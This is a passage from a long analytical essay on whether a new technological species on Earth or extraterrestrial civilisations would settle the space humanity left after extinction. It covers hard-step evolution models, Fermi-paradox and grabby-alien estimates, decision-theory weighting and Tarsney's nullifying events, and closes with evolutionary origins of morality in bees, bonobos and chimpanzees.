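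Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also assume that our existence is no evidence about how common observers are. Some philosophers think we should instead favour theories in proportion to the number of observers they predict. This rule would rule out extremely slow rates, but it would also support any bizarre theory that predicted enough observers, which is why Snyder-Beattie and colleagues don't adopt it.

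### What a rerun would have to repeat

If humans died out but other species survived, evolution would not have to start again, because the genetic code, complex cells, sex and animals would still exist. Even if intelligence had only a one-in-a-trillion chance of evolving on the early Earth, it could still be likely to evolve again now, as long as the improbable steps were early ones. The chance of a successor on Earth depends only on the steps between the surviving animals and a technological species.

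Suppose that one such step remains and has a constant chance of happening each year. The chance that it happens in time is then:

| Average wait for the remaining step | Chance within 250 million years | Chance within 1 billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million years | 92% | over 99% |
| 1 billion years | 22% | 63% |
| 10 billion years | 2.5% | 10% |
| 100 billion years | 0.25% | 1% |

A single hard step is therefore enough to make a successor unlikely, even with another billion years available. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall (2022) report in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* that researchers have concluded from the even spacing of hard steps that at most one or two occurred in the last 500 million years. Suppose there were four hard steps and human intelligence was the last. The other three would be scattered at random over the preceding 4.2 billion years,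 and the chance that at least one of them fell in the last 540 million years would be about one in three.

Their own model shows how there could be more hard steps in recent history. If catastrophes often wipe out complex animals, the steps that lead from those animals to intelligence must all happen between catastrophes, or evolution has to start them again. Observers would then see a cluster of hard steps just before their own time. The rapid growth in complexity over the last 500 million years might be such a cluster. If so, a successor would have to repeat several improbable steps.

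Carter originally proposed only two candidates for hard steps, the genetic code and "the final breakthrough in cerebral development". A successor would inherit the first but would have to repeat the second. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues, 2026) offers a conjecture about why the second might be hard. It proposes that two thresholds dominate the path to a technological society, the genetic code and symbolic language. In both cases, a code is useless without something to interpret it, the interpreter depends on the code, and feedback has to keep the two working together. All of this must emerge at once, while noise and competition push evolving populations off the narrow path that leads there. If the conjecture is right, even chimpanzees would still have to cross one of the two thresholds.

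Biologists disagree about how language arose. Some think natural selection built it gradually, as it built the eye, which would make language fairly likely to evolve again. Others think it appeared suddenly, as a by-product of changes that had other causes. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that if language required a particular combination of gene variants, none of them useful alone, it could take an extremely long time to evolve.

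### The case that no step was hard

Mills and colleagues explain our late arrival by changes in the environment. They suggest that each step might have come fairly soon after conditions allowed it. The air has reliably held enough oxygen for humans for only about the last 400 million years, or 9% of the Earth's history. Complex cells, an earlier step, probably needed some oxygen too, and there was almost none for the first half of the Earth's history. They present this as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model and don't claim to have refuted it.

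They also question whether steps that seem to have happened only once really did. An innovation may have arisen several times and left only one surviving line. For example, biologists long believed that complex cells had taken in photosynthetic bacteria and made them permanent parts of the cell only once, in the ancestors of plants and algae. Then they found an amoeba whose ancestors had done much the same thing 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three such species are known, and if they had died out long ago, we would probably not know they had existed. Or the first species to make an innovation may take over the available space and prevent others from repeating it, as humans may have done to the Neanderthals.

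If humans are now preventing other technological species from evolving, our extinction would remove that obstacle to a successor. But human interference can explain only why no second technological species has appeared since humans did, not why none appeared earlier. Mills and colleagues reply that an industrial civilisation millions of years ago might have left no evidence that we could recognise. If there was one, intelligence evolves more readily than we thought, but that civilisation evidently failed to settle space.

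Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested a version of the oxygen explanation. In their model, vertebrates could not live on land until oxygen rose 800 million years ago, and intelligence could not evolve until vertebrates moved onto land 340 million years ago. This made faster rates more probable, but over 60% of the probability remained on rates that gave intelligence less than one chance in a trillion of evolving. Here too, that figure comes largely from the range of waiting times the model allowed at the start. They object more generally that, with enough assumptions, anyone could build a model in which every step happens on schedule. That is true, but there is independent evidence for the oxygen requirements, which a model with a constant chance of success throughout the Earth's history leaves out.

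### What evolved often and what evolved once

The best direct evidence on whether technological intelligence would evolve again comes from *convergent evolution*, in which unrelated lineages arrive at similar traits. Eyes that form images evolved perhaps 40 times, so they probably weren't a hard step. Many of the abilities behind human intelligence also seem to have evolved repeatedly. Mills and colleagues list tool use in crows and several groups of mammals, and the ability to follow another's gaze in wolves, dogs, monkeys and apes. Other animals also pass learned behaviour from one generation to the next. Octopuses use tools too, although their last common ancestor with mammals was probably a tiny worm. A comparative study that Mills and colleagues quote found no higher mental ability in humans without a precursor in other animals.

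Culture that keeps accumulating seems to have arisen only once. People improve on the techniques they inherit, and over many generations have gone from stone tools to spacecraft. No other animal is known to have done anything comparable. The biologist Ernst Mayr stressed that only one of roughly 50 billion species had developed human-like intelligence. The astronomer Carl Sagan answered that the total chance of intelligence can be high if there are enough routes to it, even if each is very unlikely.

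The evolutionary record favours Mayr. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall observe that animals have been large enough to carry a human-sized brain for hundreds of millions of years, and chimpanzees have not become a technological species in the six million years since their line split from ours. The necessary traits may be common but rarely occur together. Yet one technological species in about 350 million years of land vertebrates is also what we would expect if the average wait were 350 million years. The chance of another evolving would then be about 51% in the next 250 million years and 94% in the next billion. But because of Carter's selection effect, the record is equally compatible with a far longer average wait.

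Experts differ on how likely this is. The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris considers self-conscious intelligence a likely outcome of evolution. The philosopher Toby Ord told Big Think that re-evolution offers some safety net but is "a much smaller chance than people imagine", and that complex life has only about 500 million years left. The Big Think article concludes that the return of intelligence is a safe bet. None gives a probability.

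William MacAskill is also cautious in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), where he takes the apparent absence of other civilisations as a sign that some step towards a technological species may be extremely improbable, though nobody knows which. This is a reason to doubt that a successor would evolve only to the extent that the improbable step might be a recent one. If it was the origin of life or of complex cells, a successor on Earth could still be likely, even though other civilisations would be just as rare.

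### How the cause of extinction changes the odds

Evolution repeated itself on Aldabra, a small atoll in the Indian Ocean. Rails from Madagascar settled there and lost the ability to fly, and a flood about 136,000 years ago wiped them out. When the sea fell, more rails flew over from Madagascar, and their descendants became flightless too. This was possible because the parent species had survived elsewhere. Losing flight is much easier than gaining language, but after human extinction, too, evolution would have less to repeat if closer relatives of ours survived.

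The last two columns of this table assume that no hard step remains and that the average wait equals the time humans took to evolve from the same starting point.

| Disaster | Likely survivors | Time to repeat | Chance of a technological species within 250 million years | Chance within 1 billion years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen that infects only humans | Apes and most other animals | 6 million years | over 99% | over 99% |
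| Impact that kills all large land animals | Small mammals, birds and reptiles | 66 million years | 98% | over 99% |
| Disaster that kills all land vertebrates | Fish and invertebrates | 350 million years | 51% | 94% |

If every route still includes a step that takes 10 billion years on average, the chance is at most about 10% in all three cases, and the cause of extinction hardly matters. The cause matters most if the last hard step came between the small mammals of 66 million years ago and the apes. That step might have been the combination of grasping hands, large brains and complex social life found in primates. An impact would destroy that combination, but a pathogen that killed only humans would leave it in other primates.

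The favourable case in the first row may be uncommon. *Extinction of the human species* points out that, to cause human extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across the very wide range of environments where people live. People also store food and can build shelters, so an impact or a long winter severe enough to kill them all would almost certainly kill the apes first. Apes would survive mainly if the threat were specific to humans, and even a pathogen might spread to them, since they catch many human diseases. If an artificial intelligence killed everyone and stayed in control of the planet, it could prevent any new species from taking over.

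Suppose there is a 50% chance that a hard step lies between chimpanzees and a technological species, and a further 20% chance that the last hard step lies between small mammals and chimpanzees. Then the probability that another technological species evolves is roughly 50% after a pathogen that kills only humans and 30% after a large impact. If such a species has a 50% chance of settling space, p is about 25% in the first case and 15% in the second.

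These inputs are guesses, and the evidence allows very different ones. Someone convinced that language is a very hard step could put p below 1% whatever the disaster. Someone who accepts the environmental explanation, and expects most technological species to reach space, could put it at 80 or 90% after a pathogen that spared the apes. Nobody can be confident in either extreme without knowing whether a hard step lies in the last few million years of human evolution, which is still unknown.

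## Would extraterrestrials settle the space humanity left?

Extraterrestrials could replace humanity even if every animal on Earth died with us, since almost nothing that kills humans would affect a civilisation in another galaxy. For extraterrestrials, p is the chance that a civilisation exists, or will exist, near enough to settle space that humans would have used. The recovered share, s, depends on where and when that civilisation starts and how fast it travels.

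Nobody has seen any sign of an extraterrestrial civilisation, even though the galaxy has hundreds of billions of stars and most estimates suggest that a civilisation could settle all of it in about ten million years. This puzzle is called the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked colleagues in 1950 where everybody was.

### The case that we may be alone

Astronomers often estimate the number of detectable civilisations with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, including the rate at which stars form, the fraction of suitable planets on which life appears and how long a civilisation stays detectable. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that the apparent conflict between high estimates and the lack of any detected civilisation comes from using a single best guess for each factor.

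"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives an example with nine made-up factors, which are multiplied to get the chance that a star produces a civilisation. Each factor is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Using the best guess of 0.1 for each, a star has a one-in-a-billion chance, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should contain about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it is empty is less than one in 10⁴³. But if a computer draws each factor at random from its range, 21% of the simulated galaxies are empty, because a few low draws can make the product tiny.

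They then did the same with the real factors. These are the resulting chances that no other detectable civilisation exists now:

| Basis of the estimate | Alone in the Milky Way | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| Published guesses for each factor, recombined at random | 30% | 10% |
| The researchers' own ranges | 52% | 38% |
| Own ranges, after a search of 1,000 stars finds nothing | 53% | 39% |
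| Own ranges, given that nobody has settled our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

These results depend mainly on how often life begins, which nobody knows. Sandberg and colleagues represent this uncertainty as a bell curve centred on one origin per suitable planet, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. About a third of the curve lies below one origin per 10²¹ planets, which is more rocky planets than the observable universe is thought to contain. That accounts for most of the 38%. Even when the researchers set every other factor to the most optimistic published value, the chance of being alone in the observable universe was still 32%. A much narrower curve is hard to justify because no experiment has yet shown how life begins, though someone who thought chemistry made life likely on most wet, rocky planets would reject the wide curve and the result with it.

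These percentages can't be subtracted from 100% to get p, because they concern civilisations that exist now, and a replacement could arise billions of years from now. Civilisations too far away for us to reach could also settle some of the space humanity left. Even at the speed of light, humans could reach only about 4.5% of the volume of the observable universe. But a civilisation starting today from twice our maximum range away could still reach the edge of that region, and a sphere of that radius contains about a third of the observable universe.

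### The case that others will fill the universe

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, start from when humans appeared. If intelligence requires several hard steps, the chance of completing them rises steeply with the time available. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long is about a million times as likely to produce a civilisation. Some 95% of stars will outlive the Sun, and a few will last two thousand times as long. Most civilisations should therefore appear in the distant future, around small, long-lived stars. On these assumptions, more than 99% of advanced life would appear after us, unless there were fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

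Hanson and colleagues explain humanity's early appearance in the universe by supposing that some civilisations are "grabby", meaning that they expand quickly, visibly change the space they occupy and prevent others from arising there. If such civilisations will soon fill the universe, any civilisation that evolves independently has to do so early, so our timing is no longer surprising.

Their model has three inputs:

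- The number of hard steps, which they estimate from the history of life on Earth. Their middle value is six.
- The rate at which grabby civilisations appear, which they estimate by treating our own date as a typical starting date for one.
- The speed of expansion, which they estimate from the empty sky.

Third, Hanson and colleagues conclude that grabby civilisations travel at more than half the speed of light, since we see none of them. We would see a slow civilisation's territory long before its settlers arrived, and it would usually look much larger than the full Moon. The light from a fast one arrives only shortly before the settlers do, so few observers see it coming.

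They estimate that such civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe, that each will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that our descendants would meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. If these estimates are right, p is close to 1. The recovered share would also be high, because these civilisations would have tens of billions of years to cross the space we left empty before cosmic expansion stopped them.

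The two groups agree about the Milky Way. Hanson and colleagues estimate that there is about one grabby civilisation per million galaxies, and calculate that quiet civilisations would have to outnumber grabby ones by more than 10,000 to 1 for us to expect even one other civilisation in the history of our galaxy. They disagree with Sandberg and colleagues about whether anyone lives within the next few billion light-years, where our telescopes provide much less evidence.

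The deadline is one possible explanation of our early date. Another is that planets around small stars can't support advanced life, because the stars' flares strip away their atmospheres or because one side always faces the star. In that case, there won't be many later civilisations, and humans are not especially early. Hanson and colleagues reply that this assumes life must follow a path much like Earth's, and that ocean worlds would escape most of these problems.

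Tristan Cook's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, puts both explanations into one model. Cook used the same rule of inference that Hanson and colleagues use implicitly, which treats us as a random draw from everyone living in a civilisation that has not yet expanded. He was about 85% confident that there will be no grabby civilisations in the part of the universe we can affect. In his model, the early date was mostly evidence against life around long-lived stars. When he instead assumed that those stars can certainly support advanced life, he reached the same conclusion as Hanson and colleagues. Their result therefore depends heavily on whether these small stars are habitable, which astronomers may eventually be able to check.

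### What a later civilisation could still reach

Space is expanding, and the expansion is speeding up. Galaxies that a ship could reach if it left today will be out of range for a ship that leaves later. Cosmologists handle this by measuring distance on a map that stretches along with the universe, so that galaxies stay in roughly the same place on it. On that map a ship covers a distance of

**∫ v/a(t) dt**

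where v is its speed and a(t) is the size of the universe at time t relative to today. As a(t) grows, the same speed covers less and less of the map, and the total distance approaches a limit. The volume within reach is proportional to the cube of that limit.

The loss from a short delay is tiny. A civilisation that starts 100 years late loses about 0.0000019% of the volume, by Cook's calculation. The same method gives these figures for longer delays, assuming that the later civilisation starts from Earth and travels just as fast:

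| Delay | Volume still within reach |
|---|---|
| 6 million years | 99.9% |
| 250 million years | about 96% |
| 1 billion years | about 83% |
| 10 billion years | about 15% |

So if another species on Earth reached space within 250 million years, s would be at least 0.96, as long as nobody else got to the galaxies first. For a successor on Earth, nearly all the uncertainty is in p.

Extraterrestrials start somewhere else, so their position matters as well as their timing. In a simple one-dimensional model, every civilisation can spread 10 billion light-years in each direction. They all start today, expand at the same speed and stop where they meet.

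| Other civilisations | Length humans would settle (billion light-years) | Length others would recover if humans died out | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| None within 20 billion light-years | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| One, 12 billion light-years away | 16 | 4 | 25% |
| One on each side, 12 billion light-years away | 12 | 8 | 67% |
| One on each side, 6 billion light-years away | 6 | 6 | 100% |

In the second row, humans would meet their neighbour 6 billion light-years from home. Without humans, the neighbour would expand another 4 billion light-years before reaching the limit of its range, and everything beyond that would stay empty. A more crowded universe lowers the gain from human survival in two ways. Humanity's own territory shrinks, which reduces H, and others would replace a larger fraction of H if humans were gone.

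Riché uses a simple formula for civilisations that are scattered at random in three dimensions and all start at once. If D is the average number of other civilisations able to reach a given place, the chance that at least one can reach it is 1 − e^(−D). That is 1% when D is 0.01, 28% when it is a third, 63% when it is 1 and 95% when it is 3. Almost all of the change happens between a D of 0.1 and a D of 10. Plausible densities range over dozens of orders of magnitude, so the universe is probably either nearly empty or nearly full, and a figure such as 64% or 84% is mostly an average over those two cases.

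Civilisations that arrive late would also find less fuel, because stars like the Sun burn for only about 10 billion years and a neighbour might take longer than that to arrive. Riché guesses that this lowers the recovered share by about 6%, which would reduce his estimate from 84% to 79%. The loss would be smaller if advanced civilisations ran mainly on gas that has not yet formed stars.

### Where the 84% comes from

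Riché based his estimate of p·s on two earlier models, which he chose in 2025 after reviewing the available estimates of how common spacefaring civilisations are. He added no new astronomical evidence. His conservative figure, 64%, comes from Lukas Finnveden's *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* (2019), and the 84% figure comes from Cook.

Finnveden started with the ranges that Sandberg and colleagues had used, but assumed that life was even rarer, to be cautious. He then gave little weight to densities of civilisations so high that one should already have reached the Milky Way. He also weighted each remaining density by how many civilisations exactly like ours it would produce, which gives very sparse universes little weight. Together, these adjustments leave a narrow range in which civilisations are about as common as they can be without our having met one.

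Finnveden next simulated civilisations spreading at 80% of the speed of light. For each group of galaxies, he compared when the first extraterrestrials would arrive with when humans would. On average, humans got there first in only 5% of the space within their range. Without humans, extraterrestrials would eventually have reached 64% of that space, and the other 36% would have stayed empty. The 64% figure varied between roughly 50% and 80% under different assumptions about speed, planet formation and how hard it is for life to arise.

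Cook's model is more detailed, including hard steps, the habitability of the early universe and a range of possible speeds. Riché's figure, an average loss of 16% of humanity's resources if humanity disappeared, comes from measuring the area under a curve in one of its graphs. In one scenario that the model weights heavily, about 150 grabby civilisations arise in a volume the size of the observable universe, and a civilisation from Earth would get about half the space it could have had without the others. Humans would probably not see any of the others for another 20 billion years.

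### Why the choice of decision theory matters

Both figures depend on Finnveden's second adjustment, the weighting by civilisations exactly like ours. There are two ways to defend it.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues declined to use the *self-indication assumption*, a rule about probability. The rule multiplies by a thousand the odds that the universe has a thousand civilisations like ours rather than one.

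The other is *evidential decision theory*, a rule about choice that tells people to take the action that would be the best news. If the universe is large enough, it contains exact copies of everyone on Earth, who make the same decisions because they think identically. Cook cites an estimate by the physicist Max Tegmark that the nearest copy of any given person is about 10 to the power of 10²⁹ metres away. *Causal decision theory* tells people to count only what their own action brings about, and no action here can affect somebody so far away. Under evidential decision theory, deciding to prevent extinction is also news that every copy has decided the same, so the results of all those decisions count. More depends on the decision if the universe is crowded, because it then contains more copies.

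An example with invented numbers shows how much difference this makes.

| | Sparse universe | Crowded universe |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 90% | 10% |
| Civilisations exactly like ours | 1 | 1,000 |
| Space each would settle | 100 | 5 |
| Share that others would recover | 0% | 80% |
| Weight, counting our own effects only | 0.9 × 100 = 90 | 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 |
| Weight, deciding for all copies | 0.9 × 1 × 100 = 90 | 0.1 × 1,000 × 5 = 500 |

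Someone who counts only their own effects should expect extraterrestrials to recover 0.4% of what humanity would have used, while someone who decides for all their copies should act as though the figure were 68%, even though they also think civilisations are probably sparse. The second person gives more weight to universes with more closely spaced civilisations, but only up to a point. When civilisations are very close together, each gets less space and fewer of them see an empty sky like ours.

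On the causal view, Riché's hypothesis that others would take most of humanity's space is "mostly incorrect". He reports that the recovered fraction would then be below 1% on Finnveden's starting assumptions and below 50% on Cook's. If another civilisation would do 90% as well as humans with the same resources, as Riché supposes, the gain from survival is:

| Approach | p·s | Gain from survival, as a share of H |
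|---|---|---|
| Own effects only, Finnveden's starting assumptions | below 1% | above 99% |
| Own effects only, Cook's starting assumptions | below 50% | above 55% |
| All copies, Finnveden's model | 64% | 42% |
| All copies, Cook's model | 84% | 24% |

The low figures apply to people who accept causal decision theory and also reject the self-indication assumption. A causal decision theorist who accepts that assumption already thinks a crowded universe is much more likely, and ends up with the same priorities as Finnveden.

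How much weight to give the possibility that humanity is alone in the observable universe also depends on moral views. If people care about the total amount of welfare, a thousand copies make a decision a thousand times as important. If they care about average welfare, the copies' efforts are diluted by everyone else's. In Cook's results, under the same astronomical assumptions, someone who decides for all copies and cares about the total should give that possibility 0.2% of the weight, while someone who cares about the average should give it 89%.

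Riché argues that people who are unsure which decision theory is right should follow evidential decision theory even if they give it only a small credence. The number of copies may be enormous, so far more is at stake if that theory is true. With a 1% credence and a million copies, for example, the evidential stakes are about 10,000 times the causal ones after weighting by credence. This argument has the same weakness as letting a 1% credence in an extreme view of suffering outweigh every other moral view. It also requires a common scale for the two theories' stakes, and a causal decision theorist would say that the distant copies add nothing to what a person's choice achieves. Anyone who distrusts this reasoning should treat the 84% figure as conditional on a disputed view.

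Deciding only for our exact copies may also be too narrow. In the discussion of Finnveden's essay, a reader compares a theory on which Earth is certain to have life and no other planet does with one on which every planet has a 50% chance of life. The self-indication assumption favours the first by two to one, because it makes our own existence twice as likely. Someone deciding for everybody who reasons as we do, wherever they evolved, would give far more weight to the second. Riché agrees that people's decisions are probably correlated with those of many beings who are not exact copies, and he expects this to raise the recovered share above 84%.

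None of these estimates includes a new species on Earth. Suppose a pathogen kills all humans but spares other animals, the probability p of an Earth successor is 25%, and that successor would reach 96% of humanity's space. Including it raises Riché's 84% only to about 88%, because the successor matters only for the 16% that extraterrestrials would miss. If the extraterrestrials' contribution is instead 1%, the total is about 25%, nearly all of it from the Earth successor.

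### Events that cancel the effect of preventing extinction

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2022), the philosopher Christian Tarsney considers replacement while asking whether anyone can predictably affect the far future. He compares two ways to spend $1 million. Spending it on public health in poor countries would add about 10,000 years of healthy life. Spending it on preventing extinction would, on deliberately cautious assumptions, raise the chance that civilisation survives the next thousand years by 2 in 100 trillion.

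The second grant keeps doing good only while its effect lasts. Tarsney calls any event that ends the effect an "exogenous nullifying event". A negative one destroys civilisation later, so that saving it earlier no longer makes a difference. A positive one creates a civilisation where there would otherwise be none, for example when a new species evolves on Earth or extraterrestrials arrive. After that, the region would have a civilisation whether or not humanity had survived.

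If such events happen at an average rate of r per year, the chance that none has happened by year t is e^(−rt). Tarsney multiplies the value of civilisation in each year by that chance and adds up the results. He assumes that humans spread at a tenth of the speed of light and that the average star supports 300 million people. With the public health grant worth 1, the grant for preventing extinction is worth:

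| Nullifying events per year (r) | Average wait | Value of preventing extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 1,000 years | 0.0003 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 years | 3.3 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 years | 33,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1 million years | 47 million |
| 10⁻⁸ | 100 million years | 4.4 trillion |

The two grants are equally good when r is about 0.000135 per year, or one event every 7,400 years. Tarsney considers it safe to assume that replacements arrive no more than once in a million years on average. If so, replacement alone can't make the public health grant better, and only frequent later catastrophes could.

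If humans never leave the Solar System, however, preventing extinction is better only if r is below about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸, or one event every 83 million years. The evolution of new technological species on Earth could alone push r above that threshold. If apes survived and no hard step remained, such a species might evolve in only about 6 million years. Tarsney's other assumptions are so cautious that the threshold is probably too low. If $1 million bought a reduction in risk 5,000 times as large, and the Solar System eventually held 100 times as much welfare as the Earth does now, the threshold would rise to 0.006 a year.

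Replacement can still greatly reduce the value of preventing extinction. Between the last two rows of the table, that value falls by a factor of more than 90,000, whereas MacAskill's limit was a factor of ten. The difference arises partly because Tarsney assumes that a new civilisation, as soon as it appears, has everything humanity would have had by then and does equally well. From then on, N equals H and s is 1, so humanity's survival adds only the value of what humans do before that point.

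Uncertainty about r accounts for the rest. Suppose there is a 90% chance that replacements come every million years and a 10% chance that they come every 100 million years. The average value of preventing extinction is then 0.9 × 47 million + 0.1 × 4.4 trillion, or about 440 billion. That is a tenth of what it would be if replacements were certain to come only every 100 million years, because nearly all the value comes from the 10% chance that they are that rare.

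## Do considered values depend on evolutionary origin?

If another lineage settles the space humanity left, the value of that future depends heavily on what its members want. Brauner and Grosse-Holz assume that evolution and culture influence values in ways that persist even after long reflection. People who expect other lineages to do about as well as humanity, including those who start from the mediocrity assumption, think that this influence fades or that nobody can tell whether it would make the outcome better or worse.

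### Darwin's bees

Darwin argued in *The Descent of Man* (1874) that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience once it became about as intelligent as humans. Hunger and anger are brief, and an animal soon forgets how strong they felt, but its attachment to its companions is always there. An animal that could remember its past would therefore feel dissatisfied after harming a companion to satisfy a passing impulse. Once it had language, it would also learn what its community expected of it.

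Darwin did not think that every such animal would have the same conscience. He wrote that if people grew up under exactly the conditions of hive bees, unmarried women would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters.

The philosopher Henry Sidgwick objected that a "superior bee" would look for a milder way to limit the population. Darwin answered that humans had often limited theirs by killing infant girls, so a bee's solution might be no milder. Darwin's evidence is about what intelligent animals do, while Sidgwick was asking what they would come to approve of. Most people who think about infanticide today condemn it, and contraception gives them a milder solution. But parental love pushes humans towards condemning infanticide, and a bee might feel nothing similar.

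Another critic, Frances Power Cobbe, complained that the example reversed the principles of social duty. Darwin replied that the bees' instincts serve the good of their community. On this reading, bees and humans share the principle of serving their community, but their circumstances differ. A reflective bee who learned that the hive could easily feed her brothers might then stop killing them, but a bee who thought killing them was right in itself, whatever the effect on the hive, would have no reason to stop. Darwin's example makes it plausible that moral feelings depend on evolutionary origin, but considered values depend on it only if some of those feelings don't rest on a further principle, such as the good of the community.

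The philosopher Michael Ruse and the biologist E. O. Wilson drew a stronger conclusion in *Moral Philosophy as Applied Science* (1986). They argued that genes make some ideas much easier to learn than others. For example, most languages have words for the same four basic colours. The Dani of New Guinea had very few colour words, and volunteers learned new ones about twice as fast when the words matched those four. Moral feelings can work in a similar way. Children who grow up closely together before about age six rarely feel attracted to each other later, even if unrelated, as on Israeli kibbutzim. Ruse and Wilson think that this inhibition came first and that formal taboos against incest reinforce it.

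If moral premises come from such biases, and each species has its own, intelligent species will probably disagree about morality. Ruse and Wilson imagine aliens who morally approve of cannibalism, incest, killing their parents, eating faeces and "the love of darkness and decay".

Much of that list is disgusting to humans but harmless. A civilisation that loved darkness and decay could be very happy, and most people would probably decide on reflection that its tastes were unrelated to their own values. It matters far more whether species differ in their concern for strangers and the powerless, and we can learn little about that from whether they avoid incest.

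The historian of science Robert Richards (2019), in *The Fermi Paradox in Evolutionary Ethics*, denies that a fundamentally different alien morality is conceivable. He accepts that our moral capacity evolved but holds that its judgements are objective and bind everyone. One could defend his view by saying that a species with a basic duty to kill brothers would have rules but no morality. That may be right about the word "morality", but it doesn't help us predict what such a species would do if it settled a galaxy.

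### Pressures that any social species would face

Some moral feelings may be common because they solve common problems. *Five rules for the evolution of cooperation* (2006), by the biologist Martin Nowak, summarises the conditions under which natural selection favours helping. Three of them apply to individuals who deal with each other directly. In these conditions, b is the number of surviving offspring the recipient gains from being helped, and c is the number the helper loses by helping.

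| Why helping can pay | Condition | Example with a cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The recipient is a relative | relatedness × b > c | A human sibling (relatedness ½) must gain more than 2 |
| The recipient may return the favour | chance of meeting again × b > c | With an 80% chance, the recipient must gain more than 1.25 |
| Others hear about it and reward the helper | chance that others know × b > c | With a 50% chance, the recipient must gain more than 2 |

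Love of relatives, gratitude, anger at cheats and concern for one's reputation could evolve in any animal that lives in groups and remembers how others behaved, not only in humans.

A species that reaches space must also get huge numbers of strangers to cooperate. They have to trust others they cannot watch, fund projects that benefit even those who contribute nothing, and settle who owns what. Norms of honesty and accountability help with all of this, and a society without them would probably never build a spacecraft. The philosopher Kelly Smith goes further in *Manifest Complexity*, suggesting that if sociality, reason and culture are closely enough linked, any beings capable of reflection would share some moral values.

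But these norms are useful to a civilisation whatever it wants. Slave traders could honour their contracts and guard their reputations with one another. Each condition in the table also favours helping someone who is related to the helper, who can repay, or whose treatment others will notice and care about. A chicken in a factory farm fits none of these descriptions, and neither would a digital worker with no power and no friends. So these pressures should make lineages much more alike in how their members treat partners than in how they treat the powerless. If the powerless vastly outnumber everyone else in the far future, how they are treated matters more than how partners are treated.

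### Ways of life that would pull values apart

The same pressures can also produce different feelings in animals that live differently. Male bees develop from unfertilised eggs, so a worker's relatedness is ¾ to a full sister but only ¼ to a brother. Selection favours helping a sister when her gain in reproductive success is more than 1⅓ times the worker's loss, but a brother has to gain more than 4 times that loss. For human full siblings, the threshold is 2 for both sexes. This doesn't fully explain why worker bees kill their brothers, but it means that selection favours sparing them much less strongly.

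Mating systems matter too. Female bonobos are sexually receptive for long periods without showing when they are fertile, so males can't tell which infants are their own and have less to gain from killing rivals' infants. Gareta García, Fornof and colleagues (2026) mention this in *A lethal incident during an intergroup encounter in bonobos* as an explanation for why nobody has reported infanticide by male bonobos, whereas male chimpanzees, their close relatives, do kill infants.

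Diet may affect which sex has more power. *Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently* (Bryon, Roth and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual theory that chimpanzees' patchy food increases competition and favours male-led hierarchies. On this theory, female bonobos can stay together and form alliances that keep males in check because their food is plentiful and evenly spread.

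Parental care may be the most important difference for the value of the future, since tenderness towards infants is an obvious source of concern for the helpless in general. Most octopus mothers die around the time their eggs hatch, and the young look after themselves. An octopus civilisation could hardly work like that, because each generation would have to teach the next. Its members would probably have evolved some kind of care for the young. The requirements of civilisation rule out the most extreme ways of life, but they don't determine how far such care would extend.

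### What other animals show

Researchers have compared moral or near-moral behaviour across species. *Lethal aggression in Pan is better explained by adaptive strategies* (Wilson, Boesch and colleagues, 2014) tested whether chimpanzees kill each other because humans disturb them or because killing rivals brings more territory, food and mates. The study used five decades of records from 18 chimpanzee communities and 4 bonobo communities (*Pan* is the genus of both species). The records contained 152 known or suspected killings by chimpanzees, and observers saw 58 of them. Killings were more common where there were more males and denser populations, and human disturbance made no clear difference. About two thirds were attacks on other communities, and the attackers typically outnumbered their victims by eight to one.

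Wilson and colleagues found one suspected killing in 92 years of bonobo records, compared with about 33 expected if bonobos killed as often as chimpanzees. The two species separated only one or two million years ago, so lethal violence can change a great deal in a short evolutionary time. It also varies within a species, since western chimpanzees killed much less often than eastern ones, at a rate not clearly higher than that of bonobos.

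Bonobos aren't gentle in general. Bryon and colleagues recorded 3,243 aggressive acts in 22 zoo groups and found no overall difference in aggression between bonobos and chimpanzees. Among chimpanzees, males were more aggressive than females, while female bonobos directed more aggression at males than female chimpanzees did. Gareta García and colleagues report that in 2024, four female bonobos and a male attacked a mother from a neighbouring community. Members of the attackers' community carried off her infant, who died the next day. It is the first documented death of this kind in bonobos, and the researchers think it was a by-product of the attack rather than its aim.

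A sense of fairness may be less widespread among animals than people once thought. In a 2003 experiment, capuchin monkeys exchanged tokens for pieces of cucumber, and refused more often if they saw a partner get a grape instead. They may have been objecting to unequal treatment, or they may just have been disappointed because they had seen a grape. Researchers can test between these explanations by showing an animal better food without giving it to a partner. *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals* (Ritov, Völter and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the original data from 23 studies, with 60,430 observations of 18 species, and found no evidence that the animals objected to a partner's better treatment. Human children do object, from as young as four and in every culture studied, even if they lose their own reward by refusing.

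The analysis covered only experiments in which animals accept or reject what they are offered, so other tests could still reveal a sense of fairness. If only humans have one, then living in groups and being clever are not enough to produce it. One theory is that human fairness evolved to support cooperation between people who aren't related. None of the 18 species has built a technological civilisation, which would require a lot of that kind of cooperation. A species that did build one might well acquire a similar sense of fairness along the way.

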